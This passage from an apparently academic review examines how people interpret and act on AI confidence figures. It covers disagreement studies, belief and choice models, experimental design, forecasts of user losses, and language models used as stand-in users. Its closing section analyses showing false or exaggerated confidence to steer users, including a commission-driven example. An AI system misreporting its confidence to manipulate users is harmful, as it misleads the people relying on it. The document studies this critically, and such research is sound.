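Berger and colleagues attribute the result to weak discrimination, along with a reluctance to take advice. Their pooled figures for cases of disagreement allow a comparison of the two causes:

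| Who settles the disagreement | Sides with the AI when it is right | Sides with the AI when it is wrong | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person who received the advice | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| An independent second person | 71% | 53% | 0.48 | −0.31 |

The second person, who breaks the tie, seems hardly better than someone who receives advice at telling right AI answers from wrong ones. The main difference is that she has no first answer to defend, so she sides with the AI far more often. In every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with the first person in about 34, and it was right in about 21 of those. People who received advice settled roughly 18 of the 34 disagreements correctly, while tie-breakers settled 21, about as many as someone who always sided with the AI. Advised people would have settled between 21 and 22 correctly if they had kept their d′ of 0.43 but used the best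 criterion. On these averages, most of the gap between the two methods comes from people's reluctance to give up their first answer, and neither method does much better than the AI alone because people are poor at telling when the AI is right.

The averages combine tasks with different results. In the hotel-review data, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, people could have matched the tie-breaking rule just by taking more advice. In a set of book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, their criterion for taking advice was already close to neutral, and only much better discrimination between good and bad advice would have helped.

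Part of the advantage may come from adding a person, since the rule requires a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases. The rule also gives all errors equal weight. Suppose the assistant, which is right 70% of the time, says that the translator can deduct the course. She disagrees, and a colleague breaks the tie in favour of the deduction. If she and her colleague are equally reliable and judge independently, their opinions cancel out, and the probability that the course is deductible is still 70%. Under the rule she would claim the deduction, but at a loss ratio of 3 she should not.

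### How far the tasks explain the disagreement

Much of the conflict between these results can be explained by whether the confidence signal was informative and whether users had a better alternative when it was low. Both conditions probably held for Tejeda Lemus and colleagues' best classifier, at least on some images, and showing its confidence helped. Both also held in the calibrated version of Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, where players could look up a doubtful answer without penalty. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's participants had useful confidence figures but apparently little knowledge of their own to add. In the used-car experiment, agreement was uninformative, so it could change only how often people followed the advice.

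Nizri and colleagues found that calibrating an AI's predictions barely changed how closely people's decisions followed them. Even a badly calibrated AI can be more confident in the answers that are more likely to be right, and feedback can teach people to use that pattern. This may explain some of the difference between the classifier experiment, where participants received such feedback, and the used-car experiment, where they did not.

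The remaining uncertainty is hard to resolve because no experiment here varied calibration, sensitivity and accuracy independently while showing confidence to only some people. In all of these experiments, people also had to give an answer and earned nothing by abstaining. The translator can leave the deduction out at no cost, so a calibrated 70% would save her money even if it didn't help her identify the wrong answers. These experiments therefore probably understate the value of calibrated confidence for users who can safely decline.

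## What must be measured, and how

To estimate how much people like the translator would gain from better calibration, a developer needs values for the parameters in the earlier formulas. Some of these have published estimates, but hardly any come from people using a language model. The λ of 2 in the translator's example is only an assumption, and the closest published figure comes from a task without AI. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the choices of 221 students who saw six balls drawn from one of two bingo cages and guessed which cage it was. Its estimate of the noise in their choices corresponds to a precision of about 2.6, in units of the reward for a right guess.

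| Parameter | Meaning | How to elicit it | Published estimate | Spread between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline trust (b) | Raises or lowers every reading | Ask how likely answers stated at 50% are to be right | 0.60 before feedback | Standard deviation 0.56 |
| Confidence sensitivity (w) | How much readings change with the stated figure | Ask the same at several stated levels | 0.69 before feedback | Standard deviation 1.8 |
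| Precision (λ) | How strongly choices follow payoffs | Vary the loss ratio, or combine choices with reported beliefs | About 2.6, without AI | No single figure |
| Weight on own judgement | Its influence compared with the AI's | Record beliefs before and after the advice | 0.78, against 0.51 for the AI | 8.5% of people never moved |
| Default towards accepting | The tendency to accept when both options pay the same | Multiply all payoffs by the same factor | None | Unknown |
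| Cost of checking (k) | Money and effort per check | Sell checks at different prices | About 2 cents a maze between two kinds of explanation | Unknown |
| Learning rates (η) | How far one outcome moves b and w | Ask for beliefs before and after an outcome | 0.04 to 0.55 | Up to 30-fold between groups |

The figures for b, w and the learning rates come from Li and Steyvers. The weights come from the log-odds rule of Kovach and colleagues, which did not fit their data well, and the 2 cents from the maze experiments. Wang and colleagues also fitted a precision but do not report its value. The small σ they print beside each estimate of w shows how much the estimate varied when they left out different participants, not how much people differ. The loss ratio β is missing from the table because experimenters set it. Outside the laboratory, a developer would have to find out how much users think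 they would lose from a wrong answer.

Measuring learning rates requires asking how a person reads two stated confidence levels, because an outcome can change b, w or both. At a stated 50% the log-odds are zero, so w has no effect and any change in the reading comes from b. After the rejected claim in the earlier example, the translator's reading of 50% falls from 65% to 61%, and her reading of 90% falls from 89% to 76%. Most of the second change is therefore due to w.

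A researcher can measure the cost of checking by offering users a choice between declining an answer and paying a fee to check it. If a correct answer is worth €100 and declining is worth nothing, a user who believes the answer is 89% likely to be right expects €89 from a free and effortless check. If she is equally likely to check or decline when the fee is €60, this implies that she would pay €29 to avoid the effort of checking.

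### One acceptance rate, many explanations

Suppose the translator accepts 76% of the answers that her assistant states at 90%. If P is the probability of accepting, the logit rule gives

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \lambda\left[(1+\beta)v-\beta\right]$$

With β = 3, this is one equation with two unknowns. It holds if λ is 2 and she reads 90% as 89%, which means she badly overestimates the assistant and often fails to act on her belief. It also holds if λ is 10 and she reads 90% as 78%, which is closer to the true 70%, and she then usually does what she thinks best.

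A developer who only wants to know what users lose today can ignore the difference, but it matters once conditions change. For example, if the penalty rose so that β was 4, the first user would accept 71% of these answers and the second only 25%.

Showing people more levels of confidence is of limited help in recovering their beliefs from their choices. Mu and colleagues prove that this recovery is possible if people sometimes err and the experiment includes cases close to certainty, where errors must come from noise in the choice. But they also construct two imaginary participants who would be very hard to tell apart, because their choices are nearly identical except at the extremes. One has reasonable beliefs and makes fairly noisy choices, while the other hardly moves from 50% whatever the evidence but acts very precisely on tiny differences in belief.

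The same difficulty affected the students' data. When Mu and colleagues assumed that the noise was in the choice, the students seemed to exaggerate the evidence, with weights of 2.38 on the balls they saw and 1.86 on the initial odds. The correct weights are both 1. When they assumed that the noise was in the belief, the weights were 1.05 and 0.97, not significantly different from 1. The first model fitted better because students made mistakes even when the evidence was nearly conclusive, but a researcher who had considered only the second would have concluded that the students weighed the evidence correctly. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) likewise finds that uncertain choices alone can identify how strongly a decision-maker follows expected payoffs, but provide only weak information about beliefs and values.

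### What the fitted b and w contain

Li and Steyvers avoid the problem by assuming that people answer "correct" with probability v. With the average b and w, v reaches 50% at a stated confidence of about 30%, so someone who only wanted the largest bonus would answer "correct" whenever the stated confidence was higher than that.

Real participants were probably somewhere in between. In this task a right judgement earned a bonus and a wrong one earned nothing, so the payoff difference between the two answers is 2v − 1. The log-odds of answering "correct" are then λ(2v − 1), plus a constant if people favour one answer by default. The table compares the fitted average with an invented participant who takes every figure at face value (b = 0, w = 1), has a precision of 1.7, and favours "correct" by default at odds of 1.8 to 1.

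| Stated confidence | "Correct" answers with b = 0.60, w = 0.69 | "Correct" answers from the invented participant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 32% |
| 30% | 50% | 48% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 70% | 77% | 78% |
| 90% | 89% | 88% |

The columns never differ by more than about 3 points, so the published averages are compatible with people not distorting the AI's confidence at all. The growth in w with most of the AIs is similarly ambiguous. Participants may have come to see the confidence figures as more informative, or become more consistent once they understood the task.

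### Changing the stakes

A researcher can separate belief from noise by changing the loss ratio and leaving everything else alone. Multiplying out the formula gives

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \lambda v - \lambda(1-v)\,\beta$$

For a fixed stated confidence, this is a straight line in β. It equals λv at β = 0 and falls by λ(1 − v) for each unit of β, so measurements at two stakes are enough to find λ and v.

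Suppose users accept 83% of answers given with 90% confidence when β is 1, and 46% when β is 9. The log-odds of acceptance are 1.59 and −0.16. They fall by 1.75 over eight units of β, so λ(1 − v) is about 0.22. Adding this to 1.59 gives a λv of about 1.80. Since λv and λ(1 − v) sum to λ, λ is about 2.02 and v is 1.80/2.02, or about 0.89.

The estimate of v depends mostly on the acceptance rate at the high stake. If a user accepts exactly half the time, v equals her threshold, β/(1 + β), whatever her precision. At β = 9 the threshold is 90%, and the acceptance rate of 46% is just under half, so v must be just below 90%. If both acceptance rates have a standard error of 2 points, the standard error of v is only 0.4 points, and that of λ is 0.18.

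Stakes that are close together give an imprecise estimate. With β at 1 and 2, the estimated fall would be 0.22 with a standard error of 0.19, so the data could hardly rule out that users were certain the answer was right. A third stake between two widely spaced ones helps test the model. At β = 3, these users should accept 76%, and a clearly different rate would mean that the line is not straight.

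The design also needs an option to decline without penalty. If rejecting the AI's answer means betting on the opposite one, as in Wang and colleagues' loan experiment, raising β multiplies the log-odds by the same factor whatever the user's λ and v, so the second stake adds no information about either. A forced-choice experiment can avoid this problem by penalizing a wrongly accepted answer more than a wrongly rejected one.

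A default towards accepting adds a constant to the line, which a researcher using the two-stake calculation would mistake for belief. If users lean towards accepting by two to one, the same rates of 83% and 46% mean that λ is 1.3 and v is 84%. The researcher can test for a default by doubling both the gain and the loss at β = 9. Acceptance should then fall from 46% to 27% if users have this default, but only to 42% if they have none.

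### When the stakes change the reading

The calculation assumes that people read 90% the same way at both stakes. Wang and colleagues concluded that people believe the AI less when more is at stake, which is plausible, although their forced-choice data can't establish it. Suppose a user with a λ of 2 reads 90% as 89% at the low stake and as 85% at the high one. The two-stake calculation gives a v of 85% and a λ of 2.2. That v is close to her reading at the high stake, but the calculation doesn't show that her reading changed between stakes.

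People may also give losses more weight than equal gains. If a euro lost counts twice as much as a euro gained, acceptance rates of 83% and 46% imply that users read 90% as 94%, rather than the 89% implied by equal weights. No pair of loss ratios can reveal whether losses weigh more, because doubling their weight has the same effect as doubling β.

Researchers can best answer both objections by asking people for their beliefs as well as observing their choices. If the translator reports 89% at β = 3, her payoff difference is 0.57, and her 76% acceptance rate gives a λ of 2 from a single stake. Asking at both stakes also shows directly whether her reading changes. Researchers should ask about beliefs and observe choices in separate rounds, because someone who has just written "89%" may feel bound to act on it.

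#### Paying for honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule pays people so that their best report is their true belief. The Brier score has this property, but a risk-averse person can shift her report towards 50% to make her payment vary less. The binarized scoring rule avoids this by turning the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. In one version, a person who reports a probability r that an answer is right wins with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if it is right and 1 − r² if it is wrong.

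Kovach and colleagues used a binarized rule with a $6 prize. To determine the payment, they selected one of the 160 rounds at random, and then either the belief reported before the advice or the one reported after it, so participants had the same reason to be honest about both. The slider had no starting position that could anchor answers. The researchers told participants only that truthful reports would maximise their chance of the prize, because earlier research had found that detailed explanations of the rule can make reports less truthful. They considered two common alternatives less practical for collecting two beliefs about each of 160 photographs: a list of choices between bets, and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, in which a lottery follows each report.

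The incentive to be precise is weak. Someone who is 89% confident and reports 89% has a 90.2% chance of winning the prize. If she reports 100%, she still has an 89% chance. With a $6 prize, exaggerating costs her 7 cents on average. But payment may matter less than theory suggests. In the bingo-cage experiments, paid students achieved 93.5% of the best possible success rate and unpaid students 92.3%, a difference that was not significant.

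Reports of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so Kovach and colleagues treated them as 0.5% and 99.5% to fit the log-odds rule. Replacing 100% with 99.9% instead of 99.5% would raise its log-odds from 5.3 to 6.9, so a researcher who estimates w from such reports should check that the result doesn't depend on the cutoff.

### How many people and how many choices

For n independent choices, the standard error of an acceptance rate is

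$$\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n}}$$

If the acceptance rate is 76%, estimating it with a standard error of 2 percentage points requires 0.76 × 0.24/0.02² = 456 independent choices. But choices by the same person are correlated, since some people accept nearly everything and others very little. If each person makes m choices and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the required number of choices grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. For 20 choices per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so the experiment needs about 2,190 choices, or about 110 people.

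Longer sessions are a poor substitute for more people. With 100 choices each, the experiment would still need 95 people, and no number of choices could bring this below 91. If people differ more, so that the correlation is 0.5, it needs about 240 people making 20 choices each.

These numbers are for a single acceptance rate. If an experiment compares two displays with 110 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, so it would probably miss an effect of 3 or 4 points. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged about 309 participants, enough for two or three such groups. Twenty of the 22 relied on lay people or crowd workers, and a larger sample of the same kind would not show how a tax adviser responds.

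### From the group to the individual

Pooled acceptance rates can hide what individuals do. Participants who made no random errors would also produce the rates of 83% and 46% if 46% of them read the stated 90% as more than 90%, another 37% read it as between 50% and 90%, and the rest read it as less than 50%. The two-stake calculation would then wrongly give everyone a λ of 2. Ruling this out requires the same people to face both stakes several times. If their choices are noisy, they will sometimes accept and sometimes decline at the same stated confidence and stake.

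Even then, a single person provides little data. With 20 choices at each stake, the standard error of one person's λ is about 0.75. Hierarchical estimation deals with this by assuming that individual values come from a common distribution, and pulling uncertain individual estimates towards the average. In the simplest case, the share of weight that a person's own estimate keeps is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

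where τ is the standard deviation between people and s is the standard error of her estimate. Suppose the average λ is 2 and τ is 0.5. A person whose own choices suggest 3.5, with an error of 0.75, keeps 31% of the weight, and her adjusted estimate is about 2.5.

Li and Steyvers used this method to fit six parameters per person from only 50 answers each. The averages it produces are more reliable than the values for individuals, which depend heavily on the assumed distribution. A bell curve is a poor assumption when there are distinct types of people. In the age-guessing experiment, 32 of the 377 participants never changed an estimate, and another 302 changed theirs in less than half of the rounds. Mu and colleagues, who had at most 20 choices from each student in their main dataset, instead assumed a few types, each with its own parameters, and estimated the number of types from the data.

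Before recruiting anyone, researchers can test whether an experiment can measure b, w and λ through a simulation called parameter recovery. They simulate the choices that users with known parameter values would make in the planned experiment, fit the model to those choices, and compare the fitted values with the true ones. If the fitted λ is only weakly related to the true λ in the simulation, the experiment will measure λ no better in real people.

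Simulating users who don't follow the model is also useful. Fitting Li and Steyvers's model to the choices of the invented participant who takes every figure at face value would have shown that the model can find a distortion where there is none. Li and Steyvers checked that their fitting procedure converged, but they report no recovery test. Convergence means that the procedure settled on an answer, but very different beliefs might explain the choices equally well.

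### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

Asking people how much they trust an AI is much easier than any of this. Twenty of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis collected ratings, most often of confidence, trust, mental effort, usefulness or understanding. These ratings can describe how people experienced the system, but a trust score of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any quantity in the formulas. It could reflect high baseline trust, a habit of accepting advice or a liking for the interface, and these have different effects when the stakes or the stated confidence change. Raees and Papangelis also point out that people can express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

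Ratings can even fail to identify people who ignore the AI completely. In a survey after the age-guessing task, the 32 participants who had never changed an estimate put the AI's accuracy at 62% on average, while everyone else put it at 68%. Those 32 rated their confidence in their own first estimates at 78.5 out of 100, compared with 73.5 for the others. Neither difference was significant. A group of 32 is small enough to hide a real difference, but nobody could have identified its members from these answers. Nizri and colleagues found that trust ratings hardly differed between displays even though people's decisions did.

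It is more useful to ask about frequencies, such as how many of 100 answers stated at 90% the translator expects to be right. Her reply is an estimate of v and can go straight into the model. She still has to make some choices with money at stake, because even an accurate report of v does not show how consistently she acts on it.

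## Predicting what users will do

With these measurements, a developer can forecast how many wrong answers users will accept before releasing an assistant. The calculation needs the share f(c) of answers that the assistant gives at each level of stated confidence, the true accuracy p(c) at that level, and a response model for the probability that a user accepts. For N answers,

$$\text{wrong answers accepted} = N\sum_c f(c)\,\left[1-p(c)\right]\,P(\text{accept}\mid c)$$

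$$\text{expected result} = N\sum_c f(c)\,P(\text{accept}\mid c)\,\left[(1+\beta)\,p(c)-\beta\right]$$

The result is in units of what a right accepted answer gains, which for the translator is €100.

### A thousand answers stated at 90%

Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%, and 700 are right. With a loss ratio of 3, the forecast depends on the user as follows.

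| User | Accepts | Of which wrong | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that 70% are right, makes no random errors | 0 | 0 | €0 |
| Knows that 70% are right, λ = 2 | 400 | 120 | −€8,000 |
| Reads 90% as 89%, λ = 2 | 760 | 230 | −€15,200 |

The forecast is most useful for judging a change. If the developer recalibrates the assistant so that it states 70% for these answers, the average reader in Li and Steyvers takes this as 77% and accepts about 530 of them. She loses €10,600, so recalibration saves €4,600. If the weighting curve of prospect theory replaces the log-odds line, she accepts about 580 answers before the change and 230 after it, which saves nearly €7,000. Recalibration helps under both reading rules, but the saving is about 50% larger with the weighting curve.

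Most assistants state more than one confidence figure. The next table gives a forecast for an invented batch of 1,000 answers, with the same average reader and λ = 2.

| Stated confidence | Answers | True accuracy | Read as | Accepted | Of which wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 60% | 77% | 160 | 64 | −€9,600 |
| 90% | 500 | 70% | 89% | 380 | 114 | −€7,600 |
| 99% | 200 | 90% | 98% | 172 | 17 | +€10,300 |

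The user accepts only about half of the 300 answers given at 70% confidence, but each one she accepts costs her €60 on average, so she loses more on them than on the 500 answers given at 90%. A developer who worried only about errors made with high confidence would miss the larger loss.

### Which numbers matter most

The 1,000 answers at 90% lose about €15,000. The table changes one parameter at a time and rounds the results to the nearest €1,000.

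| Parameter | Lower value | Result | Higher value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (λ), 2 | 1 | −€13,000 | 4 | −€18,000 |
| Baseline trust (b), 0.60 | 0 | −€13,000 | 1.2 | −€16,000 |
| Confidence sensitivity (w), 0.69 | 0.45 | −€13,000 | 1 | −€16,000 |
| True accuracy (p), 70% | 65% | −€30,000 | 75% | €0 |
| Loss ratio (β), 3 | 2 | +€8,000 | 4 | −€36,000 |

True accuracy and the loss ratio matter most because they determine what each accepted answer gains or loses. The user's psychology affects only how many answers she accepts, so it can only move the result between −€20,000 and €0. A developer should check the assistant's answers before studying its users. Even with 100 checked answers, the estimate of true accuracy has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, about the difference between losing €15,000 and breaking even. The psychological parameters matter when the developer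 compares displays, since a new display doesn't change p or β.

The forecast also assumes that, at a given stated confidence, a user is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. Real users usually accept right answers a little more often. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, people accepted about 72% of the AI's right answers and 61% of its wrong ones across all four displays.

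If the translator still accepted 760 answers but had this modest ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, about 558 would be right and 202 wrong. She would accept only a ninth fewer wrong answers, but her net loss would shrink from about €15,000 to about €5,000 because her gains and losses nearly cancel out. A developer who needs a financial forecast should therefore measure acceptance separately for right and wrong answers.

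### New people, new tasks and new displays

Even a correct model predicts averages far better than individual results. A translator who asks 20 such questions would lose about €300 on average, but chance alone produces a standard deviation of about €720. Roughly a third of users exactly like her would end with a gain.

A model's accuracy also depends on how much the new situation differs from the one that supplied its data. Li and Steyvers apparently tested their model on the same judgements they had fitted it to. Wang, Lu and Yin set a harder test by predicting the loan decisions of people left out of the fit, and their best model only matched logistic regression. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) reports a clearer success with a model that treats AI assistance as a change in how people weigh the facts of a case. The model predicted people's decisions about diabetes cases better than competing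 models did under three kinds of assistance, even with little training data. Each of these studies tested predictions within a single task.

Economists have used choices between lotteries to study how well models predict behavior when the task changes. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) found that economic models predicted choices in new sets of lotteries more reliably than two machine-learning algorithms did. A later review, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), adds that the algorithms predicted better within a set, and that the economic models had the advantage only when the new lotteries differed from the old ones.

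If the same holds for AI advice, a developer with plenty of data on an existing product should use a flexible statistical model to forecast next month's behaviour, and a model with explicit beliefs and payoffs to forecast what happens when the stakes change. But users of an assistant have to estimate the probabilities and payoffs, which people in a lottery are shown. Small changes in setting can also have large effects, since reliance on confident phrases differed widely between two nearly identical trivia tasks.

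### Measuring accuracy instead of beliefs

A developer can avoid modelling beliefs. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) considers tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a statement is true. Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true, and let V(x) be the share of statements people classify correctly when they see x. V(x) already includes the effects of misreading, noise, effort and people's own knowledge, so the developer doesn't need to separate them.

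Someone who always followed the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If people's accuracy, V(x), is higher, they should decide the case, and if it is lower, the AI should decide alone. The shape of V also determines whether it helps to hide information. Suppose the AI rates one statement at 40% and another at 80%. It could show both figures, or show 60% for each. If V is convex (curves upwards), the average of V(0.4) and V(0.8) is at least as high as V(0.6), so showing the exact figures is at least as good.

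To estimate V, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 people in July 2024 to check 30 statements each, drawn from a database based on Wikipedia. Participants saw an assessment derived from GPT-4o, could look things up online, and learned the right answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of a $20 prize that grew with the accuracy of their stated probabilities. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% if they had followed the AI.

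The averages were similar, but results varied widely with the AI's assessment, x. When the AI was completely unsure (x = 50%), people were right 62% of the time. When x was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI was certain were true than on those at 50%. V was approximately convex, so the best design lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and shows people its exact assessment for the rest.

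In September 2024, another 2,000 people tried this design and four others, with eight statements under each.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its assessment of the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people get no case-by-case assessment of the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the exact assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
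| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything with no case-by-case assessment | 67.3% | 68.9% |

No prediction missed by more than 1.6 points, which is impressive for displays that nobody had tried. But the designs where the AI decides the cases it is confident about were partly easier to predict. In the best design, the AI decided more than half of the cases, and the researchers calculated its accuracy on those from its calibrated probabilities, so only the remaining cases tested a prediction about people. V was also less accurate about how much a confidence display helps people, which matters most to someone designing one. It predicted that showing the exact assessment would raise people's accuracy by 6.2 points over showing none, but the measured gain was 3.5.

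The display with three levels provides stronger evidence. The simplest alternative forecast assumes that people will be as accurate with the AI's assessment as they are on the same cases without it. It predicts accuracies of 61% at the lowest level and 74% at the highest, while V predicts 73% and 79%. Participants scored 73% and 78%.

#### Where the method fails

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This assumption fails when the AI and its users know the same things. Suppose a display shows 50% for a mixture of statements that the AI knows are true and statements it knows are false. A person with the same knowledge as the AI would classify all of them correctly. If the display also shows 50% for statements about which the AI is truly unsure, the same person would be right only half the time on those. In the experiment, the statements that GPT-4o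 found easy were probably also somewhat easier for people, which would explain why people did better without assessments than V predicted.

The assumption also implies that wording makes no difference, so users would respond to "likely" as they would to the probability it stands for. The experiment did not test this, because every display used numbers, but the trivia games give good reason to doubt it.

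The AI's figures must be calibrated as well. V can't predict what the translator does when the assistant states 90% but is right only 70% of the time. The assistant's developer would first have to recalibrate it, then show users the corrected figures and record their average gain or loss at each one. This would replace b, w and λ with a single measured curve, but the curve would hold only for those users and stakes. If the tax office doubled its penalty, the developer would have to measure the curve again, whereas the logit model could at least give an estimate.

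V also doesn't explain why people do worse than the AI. To explain that, Agarwal and colleagues still had to fit a belief model. They estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's information would add only 0.1. On these estimates, telling people to trust the AI more would not address the main problem. The earlier study of radiologists, however, found that they neglected the AI's information but were not overconfident, so a developer can't assume either cause in advance.

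The August 2026 version of the study uses the 2024 curve to forecast the effect of a better AI, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which was right on 86.4% of statements by itself. People who decided every case with its help would be right 83.0% of the time, less often than the AI alone. The best design would leave 13.9% of cases to people and reach 86.7% accuracy. These forecasts were calculated without new participants and assume that people would respond to a probability from this system as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

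### When users watch each other

All the forecasts so far treat users as independent, but people also notice how their colleagues use an assistant. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated populations of 400 users who repeatedly solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. They choose by a logit rule with a precision of 10, and learn how good the AI is from their own results and those of their neighbours. In some simulations, accepting without checking also becomes more attractive when neighbours do it:

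$$U_{\text{accept}} = \text{trust} - \text{cost} + s\,\pi$$

Here π is the share of neighbours who accepted without checking in the previous round, weighted by their influence, and s is the strength of this social pressure.

With a poor AI and hard tasks, raising the pressure s from 0 to 0.6 reduced the share of answers that users checked from 29% to 0.2%. Over-reliance, which counts each unchecked wrong answer as one and each unchecked partly right answer as half, rose from 0.30 to 0.52. When users learned from their neighbours' results without this pressure, their levels of trust became more similar, but average over-reliance did not change.

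In a simplified version of the model, a population can tip abruptly from checking to not checking, but only if precision times s is greater than 4. At the translator's precision of 2, s would have to exceed 2, meaning that colleagues' approval was worth more than €200 per answer. The full simulation showed no abrupt tipping even when the product was above 4. But a weaker pressure of s = 0.3 would still raise the translator's acceptance rate from 76% to 85% if all her colleagues accepted answers without checking, which would cost her about €1,900 more per 1,000 answers.

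Biswas also simulated remedies, starting from a population in which s was 0.3 and users checked only 4% of answers. Making checking visible to others raised this to 100%, reducing the social pressure raised it to 17%, and cutting the effort of checking by three-quarters raised it to 12%. The ranking depends heavily on the strength chosen for each remedy. Visible checking had a social effect of 1.0, more than three times the opposing pressure, and weaker versions only partly restored checking.

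None of these figures comes from measurements of people. The only comparison with real behaviour is that the model qualitatively reproduces known patterns, such as lower trust after users see an AI's errors. In the model, social pressure can undermine checking. This is a hypothesis that a company could test by showing some teams how often their colleagues check.

### Language models as stand-ins for users

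A developer could ask a language model to play the user instead of recruiting people to try each new display. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested this with Rel-A.I., a 2025 experiment by Zhou and others. In that experiment, 50 people saw a question and the beginning of an AI's answer, then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Wang and Hu gave language models the same 90 questions. The table shows reliance averaged over the five subjects the questions covered.

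| | Strong phrases | Moderate phrases | Weak phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 54% | 9% |
| Mistral Small | 43% | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 35% | 22% | 0.3% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 93% | 93% | 77% |

Mistral Small's predictions came closest to people's reliance rates, but were still off by an average of 22.5 points across the 15 combinations of subject and phrase strength. Always predicting people's overall average would have been off by 27.2 points, and repeating the experiment with 50 new people would have been off by about 2.5. Mistral Small predicted differences between subjects less accurately than a rule that assumes there are none (an error of 8.3 points against 4.6). Giving the simulated users different personalities brought Phi-3.5 mini's overall rates closer to people's, but increased its errors about differences between subjects.

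Still, Mistral Small and Qwen2.5 72B ranked the conditions in much the same order as people did. A developer might use such a model to choose which phrases to test on people, but not to estimate how often people will rely on them. The evidence is also limited. Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so current frontier models may do better. They compared the models with published averages from a single experiment, and had to guess which phrase had been paired with which question.

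Simulated customers also differ from real people in whole conversations with an AI agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers understated the agent's success on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English.

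*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative, and objected less often when something went wrong. But Mistral Small and Qwen2.5 72B relied on confident answers far less than people did, so scaling down their acceptance rates to correct for excess cooperation would have made their forecasts worse.

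## When the confidence report is chosen for its effect on the user

The models so far take the stated confidence as given and predict what a user does with it. Anyone who has such a model can also use it to choose the figure that produces the response they want. Suppose a developer knows an answer is 80% likely to be right, so the translator gains €20 on average by accepting it. If the display shows 80%, the average reader in Li and Steyvers, with λ = 2, accepts such answers 65% of the time. If it shows 99%, she accepts 86%. For answers that are 70% likely to be right, which she should decline, the developer could show 1% and cut her acceptance rate from 53% to almost zero.

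Over 100 answers of each kind, the false figures would raise the user's gain from about €200 to about €1,700. But a developer who earns a commission on every accepted answer could use the same model to show 99% confidence for both kinds. The user would then accept 86% of each, and her gains and losses would cancel out.

### Exaggerating for the user's benefit

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested confidence reports chosen to help the user. Participants answered questions with two possible answers, such as which of two periods a painting came from or whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic. They placed a pointer on a scale between the two answers, further from the middle if they were more confident. A marker then showed the AI's answer and confidence on the same scale, and participants could move their pointer. The "AI" was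 really the average response of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated (an expected calibration error of about 7 points).

The researchers first collected responses from 49 to 79 people per task. Depending on the task, people moved their pointer in 35% to 56% of cases, so the user model has two stages. One small neural network predicts whether a person moves the pointer at all, and a second predicts how far. The researchers then looked for a better way to display the AI's confidence. With c as its confidence in the answer it recommends and c′ as the displayed figure, they used

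$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'} = m + s\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where m and s cannot be negative. This is the log-odds line again, but here the system applies it before the user sees the number. With m = 1 and s = 1, for example, the display turns 50% into 73%, 70% into 86% and 90% into 96%. The researchers chose the m and s that gave the best final answers according to the user model, counting both accuracy and confidence. The fitted m was large, so even hesitant advice appeared fairly confident.

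They then recruited 50 new people in the United States for each task and showed them either the original or the exaggerated figures. On nearly all tasks, accuracy and confidence in the right answer rose more with the exaggerated figures. They repeated two of the tasks in the United Kingdom, where final accuracy with the exaggerated figures was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for photographs of cities. The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant for the two countries combined (p = 0.009).

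The data from the first group suggest why exaggeration helped:

| Task | People alone | Advice alone | People after seeing the original advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 64% | 90% | 76% |
| Cities | 71% | 88% | 77% |
| Sarcasm | 73% | 78% | 76% |
| Income | 70% | 78% | 74% |

The advice was more accurate than the participants on every task, and they followed it too little, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have raised their accuracy. The gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was best. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people became better at telling good advice from bad. The researchers also told the first participants that the advice was right about 80% of the time. If the later participants were told the same, that figure understated the advice's accuracy on paintings, which was 90%, and the exaggeration may partly have corrected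 for this.

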